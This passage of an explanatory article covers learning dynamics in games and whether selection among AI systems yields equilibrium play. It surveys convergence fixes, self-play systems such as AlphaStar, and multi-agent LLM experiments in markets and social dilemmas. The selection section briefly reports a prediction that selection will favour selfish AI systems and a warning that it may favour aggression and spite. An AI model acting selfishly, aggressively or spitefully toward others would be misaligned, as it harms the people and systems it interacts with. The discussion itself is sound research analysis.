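This follows from the volume argument. Nearby paths can converge to a point only if a small region of starting points shrinks towards it. A policy that uses every action corresponds to finite score differences, and a region around those differences can't shrink to a point because its volume is constant. As policies approach a pure equilibrium, the score differences grow without limit, so the region can move off to infinity while the policies converge. If an equilibrium uses only some of the actions, the same argument applies to the game restricted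 to those actions.

This is consistent with the convergence of good rock-paper-scissors in a single population, where volume can shrink because a strategy's payoff depends on the shares in its own population. Each learner's payoffs here depend only on what the other learners do.

For exponential weights and similar rules, Flokas and colleagues also proved that any set of policies that attracts all nearby paths must contain at least one pure outcome. The attracting cycles that Biggar and Papadimitriou found are consistent with this result, since they run from one pure outcome to the next.

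### Changing the algorithm so that play settles

Learning in separate rounds makes the cycling worse. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the players about 0.5% further away each round, so their distance from equilibrium doubles in about 140 rounds. Researchers have several ways of dealing with this:

| Change | What converges | In which games |
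|---|---|---|
| Average all past play | The average, to Nash equilibrium | Two-player zero-sum |
| Optimistic updates | The current policy, to Nash equilibrium | Two-player zero-sum with one equilibrium, if steps are small |
| Penalise departures from a reference policy | The current policy, to an approximate equilibrium | Two-player zero-sum |
| Add best responses to a population of agents | A mix of the agents, to Nash equilibrium | Finite two-player zero-sum |
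| Discount old payoffs, as Wu and colleagues do | The current policy drops dominated actions, including iteratively dominated ones | All finite games |

Players' strategies can be averaged without changing the learning rule. In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player's regret is 0.01, neither can gain more than 0.02 by deviating from the averages. In other games, as *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) explains, the average of joint play is only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This average may not converge. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk found that in Shapley's game, their class of no-regret rules leads either to the equilibrium or to the same ever-lengthening cycle as fictitious play.

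Averaging is also awkward with neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't give a network that plays the average of their policies. One solution is to store old versions and pick one at random before each game. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) notes that averaging is easy in a simulation, but in real populations it needs long records, which are expensive, and the average doesn't describe the population at any particular time.

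An optimistic learner counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before it, which amounts to predicting that the next payoff will continue the recent trend. In the matching pennies example, this change turns the 0.5% growth per round into a 0.5% decline. However, when Wu and colleagues tested algorithms with optimism and other forms of bias towards recent payoffs in their game, none removed all the iteratively dominated actions efficiently.

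Regularisation can also change the payoffs. Suppose a penalty of strength τ lowers a learner's payoff for moving away from a reference policy. In matching pennies with a 50–50 reference, play then spirals in to the equilibrium at rate τ. In most games, the penalty shifts the resting point, and a dominated action keeps some probability, at most e^(−d/τ) times the ratio of its probability to the dominating action's in the reference policy.

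This bias gradually disappears if the resting point is repeatedly made the new reference and the process restarted. With d = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, each repetition cuts the ratio by at least 39%, so less than 1% of the original ratio remains after ten repetitions.

### Self-play and old opponents

Many game-playing systems learn by self-play, or training against copies of themselves, which can lead them to cycle. Suppose each agent is a point (a, b) on a plane and earns ab′ − ba′ against an agent at (a′, b′). An agent training against a copy of itself improves fastest by moving at right angles to the line joining it to the origin, so it travels around a circle and returns to where it started after a full turn. Each version beats the one just before it but loses to those between half a turn and a full turn behind it.

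Lechon-Alonso and colleagues call this the disc game. They show how to write essentially any symmetric two-player zero-sum game as a sum of disc games, at least approximately, even if the agents differ in many traits. In these coordinates, the replicator dynamic becomes a set of coupled oscillators, which repeatedly return to near their starting point.

Keeping old opponents solves the problem in the disc game. An equal mix of all the versions around the circle earns zero against every agent, so no agent can exploit it. At each stage, the general method adds an agent that plays a best response to an equilibrium mix of the existing agents. In a finite zero-sum game, this method must end at a Nash equilibrium, but it may have to add nearly every strategy first.

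DeepMind used a looser version of this idea for AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Its main agents trained against a league of current and past agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. DeepMind's DeepNash, which reached expert human level at the board game Stratego in 2022, used the other approach, penalising departures from a reference policy and updating that policy from time to time.

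Both systems show that these remedies can work with large neural networks, but the guarantees in the table do not apply to them because they assume exact best responses or exact payoffs, which a network only approximates. Wins against people are also weak evidence that a policy is close to equilibrium, since human opponents may never find its weaknesses. A more direct test is to freeze the policy and train a new agent solely to beat it. This gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is, because a better-trained opponent might win by more.

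## Does selection among AI systems lead to equilibrium play?

The as-if argument in economics can also be made about AI systems. Users switch to the systems that earn them more, investors fund the companies behind those systems, and rivals copy the systems' designs. After enough of this selection, the surviving systems should play as game theory predicts, whether or not anyone built them to.

Natural selection needs only variants, successors that resemble their predecessors, and differences in how fast variants spread. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects AI to meet all three conditions, because companies adapt models to different purposes, build new versions on old ones, and copy designs that work better than their own. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe similar selection pressures from developers, consumers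 and regulators, who decide which models to use, copy or ban.

Neither work predicts equilibrium play. Hendrycks predicts that selection will favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at the expense of others. Hammond and colleagues warn that selecting systems for doing better than their rivals may favour aggression and spite. A system can beat its rivals by lowering their payoffs more than its own, which is not the same as playing a best response. To get from selection to equilibrium, the argument needs four more premises:

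- Systems spread because they earn more, and not for other reasons.
- The better strategy is among those competing.
- Selection is strong enough, and the population large enough, to outweigh chance.
- Play eventually settles.

### How people select AI systems

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a finished model as the organism and its training as the organism's development. It states conditions under which selection operates among models while their tasks stay roughly the same, but it doesn't specify which dynamic that selection follows. The table matches some features of AI selection with the dynamics they most resemble. These are only analogies, since users and companies don't follow the formulas that the theorems assume.

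| How selection happens | Closest dynamic | What the theory says |
|---|---|---|
| Users copy a peer whose system earned more | Replicator or another monotone dynamic | A strategy dies out if another pure strategy strictly dominates it, but play may cycle |
| Users choose what most others use | Majority copying | A dominated strategy can take over |
| Users try systems from a public list | Smith | A dominated strategy can survive if play keeps moving |
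| Developers release designs nobody uses yet | Innovative dynamics | The best response dynamic eliminates dominated strategies, but BNN and Smith may not |
| Everyone upgrades at the same time | Discrete-time replicator | A strategy that only a mixture dominates can survive |
| Payoffs shift as rivals change | Cycling or chaotic play | Play may never reach equilibrium |

Several of these usually happen at once. Users also upgrade at different times, which makes the process more gradual than the discrete model.

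The first premise is doubtful too. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that their model of users copying one another leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and any preference unrelated to payoffs. Any of these could keep people using a system that earns them less.

### A market for arithmetic

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from text and respond to written instructions. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put twenty agents in a market for solving arithmetic problems. The agents all ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

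Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, accuracy didn't matter, but each token (a short piece of text) that the agent wrote cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. Agents knew nothing about the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not work out a better strategy by reasoning.

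Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that penalized errors and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without selection, in which they replaced two random agents each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in that version, though the change was not statistically significant with ten runs. Selection probably caused the fall to 10%, since rewriting prompts alone seems, if anything, to raise accuracy.

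This result supports the idea that selection can shape AI behaviour without any reasoning. But selection had not produced the best possible behaviour by the end of the experiment. Agents in the token market still wrote 160 tokens per answer on average, and so lost 60 units per round. An agent that always used fewer than 100 tokens would never have gone bankrupt. The experiment also provides little evidence about equilibrium, because an agent's earnings did not depend on how the others answered.

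### When a dominated strategy wins by luck

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, studied a game in which payoffs do depend on other players' choices. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a prisoner's dilemma repeated 1,000 times, with 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), and turned the strategies into computer programs. In each match, an agent used a program picked at random from those written for its attitude.

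In one version, called Refine, the language model criticised and rewrote its first draft. GPT-4o's strategies then earned the following average payoffs per round, where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1:

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2.20 | 2.57 | 2.63 |
| Cooperative | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

The cooperative attitude strictly dominates the aggressive one by a margin of 0.33. Willis, Du and colleagues simulated selection with a Moran process, in which one agent at a time is replaced by a copy of another, and agents with higher total payoffs are more likely to be copied. In 100 runs that each started with four agents of each attitude, the aggressive attitude took over the whole population 19 times.

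This happened because the population was small. At the start, an aggressive agent earns about 0.88 times as much as a cooperative one. If this ratio r stayed constant, a type that starts with i of N agents would take over with probability

(1 − r^(−i)) / (1 − r^(−N)).

The dominated attitude has a 19% chance of surviving with 4 agents out of 12, but only about a 1 in 20,000 chance with 40 out of 120. Selection would therefore almost always remove it from a much larger population.

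Willis, Du and colleagues call these final populations equilibria because they can no longer change without new arrivals. But an all-aggressive population is not a Nash equilibrium here, since a single system that switched to cooperating would raise its payoff from 2.20 to 2.53.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. Besides Refine, there was a Default prompt, which asked for a strategy directly, and a Prose prompt, which disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, the measured payoffs show that cooperation strictly dominates aggression:

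| Model and prompt | Aggressive payoff relative to cooperative | Aggressive takeovers, starting with 4 of 12 | Aggressive takeovers, starting with 8 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Default | 45% | 2% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Default | 51% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Refine | 58% | 4% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Default | 60% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Prose | 67% | 5% | 32% |
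| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Default | 81% | 14% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Prose | 82% | 12% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Refine | 91% | 23% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Refine | 93% | 27% | 62% |

Chance alone would give 33% and 67%. Selection works against the dominated attitude in every row, but it has little effect when that attitude earns almost as much as its rival.

### Larger populations

Willis, Zhao and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of three language models and either a selfish or a collective attitude. In every generation, each user looked at one random peer and copied that peer's setup with probability

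1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is how much more the peer earned on a scale from 0 to 1, and β, the strength of selection, was 1. A user copies someone who earned 0.1 more with probability 52.5%, and someone who earned 0.1 less with probability 47.5%. This rule is monotone, so in a very large population without mutation it eliminates any strategy that another pure strategy strictly dominates. But it is slow. At a margin of 0.1, the dominated strategy needs about 92 generations to become 100 times rarer relative to the other. The simulation also included random changes of attitude at a rate of 0.25%, enough to keep such a strategy at about 5% in a population with only two strategies.

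One of the games was a public goods game with 20 rounds. Players could keep one unit or contribute it, in which case it doubled and the whole group shared it equally. In the only Nash equilibrium outcome, nobody ever contributes. After 2,000 generations, players in groups of 64 were close to equilibrium, contributing in 4% of their decisions, while players in groups of four contributed in 65%.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues suggest that groups made up entirely of collective users explain the difference. Such groups earn a lot and arise by chance more often when groups are small. The copying rule was the same in both settings, but selection came close to equilibrium in one and stayed far from it in the other. Where it came close, nearly everyone was worse off than if all had contributed.

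### Selection for a strategy that hurts its user

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies selection among five commercial models in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes fewer than 120 units in total, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

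Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed 2 units per round, exactly its fair share. Qwen3-235B usually did the same for nine rounds and then contributed nothing in the last. When they play this way, a group of one Qwen player and five Gemini players ends up 2 units short. When p is 0.9, Qwen's expected payoff is 0.1 × 22 = 2.2 units, and each Gemini player's is 0.1 × 20 = 2. If Qwen had contributed 2 units in the last round, all six would have kept 20.

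Qwen loses 17.8 units by holding back the last 2, but still earns more than the others in its group. Huynh and colleagues used the same copying formula as Willis, Zhao and colleagues, and assumed that new models arrive rarely. When the population was a single group, selection favoured Qwen. At p = 0.9, groups reached the target 47% of the time under selection, compared with 76% if someone had picked a model at random.

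In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection favoured Gemini at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Most of Gemini's competitors played at other tables, so an agent got less of an advantage from lowering the payoffs at its own table. Selection switched from favouring Qwen to favouring Gemini once the population reached seven or eight agents. With few competitors, selection can therefore favour a strategy that is bad for everyone, including its user.

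At p = 0.1, selection favoured Qwen in both populations, and the result was far from equilibrium. A group of six Qwen players typically contributes about 108 units and misses the target, so each player's expected payoff is 0.9 × 22 = 19.8 units, compared with 36 for a player who contributes nothing. None of the five models played that way at this risk level with the standard prompt, so selection could not favour that strategy.

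### Starting points and coarse selection

Even with the same model and rule, the result can depend on how the first agents behave. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a game in which one player gives away some money and the recipient gets twice that amount. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes compare this to the release of new models.

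Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In those runs, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their money. In the other two, they gave 44% and 47%. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold of initial giving above which cooperation grows. Claude's new agents tended to be more generous than the survivors they learned from, so selection may not have caused all of the increase.

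*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) applies the replicator dynamic to three personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Without communication, which persona takes over can again depend on the starting mix. When agents can communicate, most paths lead to the benevolent persona.

Selection can also be too coarse to remove poor strategies. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with two copies of each of twelve strategies, two of which were language models. They multiplied the number of copies of each strategy by the square of its payoff relative to the average, then rounded to a whole number. Under this rule, a strategy with two copies stays at two if it earns between about 87% and 112% of the average. In one tournament, the number of copies of each strategy did not change over five phases, so even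 a strategy that chose at random survived.

In another tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, so players had little reason to build trust. Google's model cooperated 2% of the time and grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 agents. OpenAI's model cooperated 96% of the time and was gone by the third phase. The selection argument predicts this outcome when a strategy's disadvantage is large and selection is strong.

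### Do language models avoid dominated choices?

The game that Huynh and colleagues used also tests whether models avoid dominated choices without any selection. When p is zero, there is no disaster to prevent, so every unit contributed simply lowers the player's payoff. The table shows average contributions out of 40 units:

| Model | Standard prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording with goal stated |
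|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The standard prompt stated that the group "must" reach the target and never mentioned maximising the player's own money, so players who contributed may have been following instructions rather than failing to see which choice pays more. The last column is a better test because its prompt specified that only the player's own final cash mattered. Under that prompt, Claude and Gemini almost completely stopped contributing, Qwen contributed much less, and Grok still gave away 92% of its money. GPT contributed almost nothing under all three prompts.

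Understanding the payoffs does not guarantee good play either. Huynh and colleagues separately asked the models whether contributing or keeping the money would earn more at different positive risk levels. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, but contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. A very cautious player might do this too, so it is weaker evidence of poor play than the contributions at zero risk.

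In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had four openly available language models play 144 games with two actions per player. All four came closest to equilibrium play when both players had a dominant action, and did worse the more steps of reasoning it took to find the equilibrium. In games with two equilibria, three of the models coordinated in only 17–33% of pairings. GPT-OSS, which reasons before answering, did so in 44–56%, about as often as people.

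Larger games show even more clearly that avoiding dominated actions is different from finding an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on games with two or three actions per player. Some of the larger test games had twelve actions but could be reduced to three by repeatedly deleting dominated actions. Models trained with one method succeeded 95% of the time in these games, but only 7% of the time in games where all twelve actions were relevant.

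Some equilibria also require randomness, and *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that language models struggle to choose actions with the probabilities they are told to use. A population could still reach equilibrium if a third of the agents always played Rock, a third Paper and a third Scissors. But Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models. If nearly all agents are copies of one model that favours Rock, the population will favour Rock too.

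### Can reasoning, testing or large losses save the argument?

Capable agents might avoid a dominated strategy because they can work out that another is always better. The results with a stated goal partly support this, and stronger models may do better, since Huynh and colleagues chose models that companies might deploy in large numbers. But an agent can only change its own actions. It can't replace itself with a different model, and users who choose between models may see only recent earnings. Dominated play would still disappear if agents or users kept good enough records to compare strategies under the same conditions.

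Better reasoning does not guarantee that play reaches equilibrium. Agents who always choose the best response to current play never adopt a strictly dominated strategy, but they still cycle in bad rock-paper-scissors. Better reasoning helps mainly when deleting dominated strategies leaves only one outcome, or when agents can predict one another well enough to coordinate.

Designers could also remove bad strategies before release. Willis, Du and colleagues had models write complete strategies partly so that developers could inspect and test them in advance. If agents meet in random pairs, testing a strategy against every available opponent is enough to show whether another strategy dominates it, because its payoff against any mixture is a weighted average of those results. Larger groups are harder to test. Five models can fill six seats in 210 combinations, ignoring seat order. Huynh and colleagues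 tested the 55 combinations that contain one or two different models.

Designers can use testing to eliminate dominated strategies for known designs and opponents, provided they measure the payoffs that matter. New rivals require new tests, since a strategy that was never best against the old rivals may be best against the new ones. Testing doesn't ensure that play converges to equilibrium, because play can cycle even when no strategy is dominated.

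The third reply is that strategies with large losses disappear quickly, so only minor mistakes survive. Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment fits this well, since aggression rarely took over when it earned about half as much as cooperation. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) explains that scaling up all payoffs by the same factor strengthens selection in finite populations. Under the copying formula above with β = 1, raising a payoff gap from 0.1 to 1 increases the chance of copying the better strategy from 52.5% to 73%.

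This makes badly dominated strategies less likely to survive, but they still can. In simulations of the Smith dynamic, one strategy survived even though it always earned two thirds of a win less than another. Large losses also don't guarantee equilibrium. By missing a payment, Qwen lost 17.8 of the 20 units it could have kept, but selection in a population of six still favoured it because its competitors lost slightly more.
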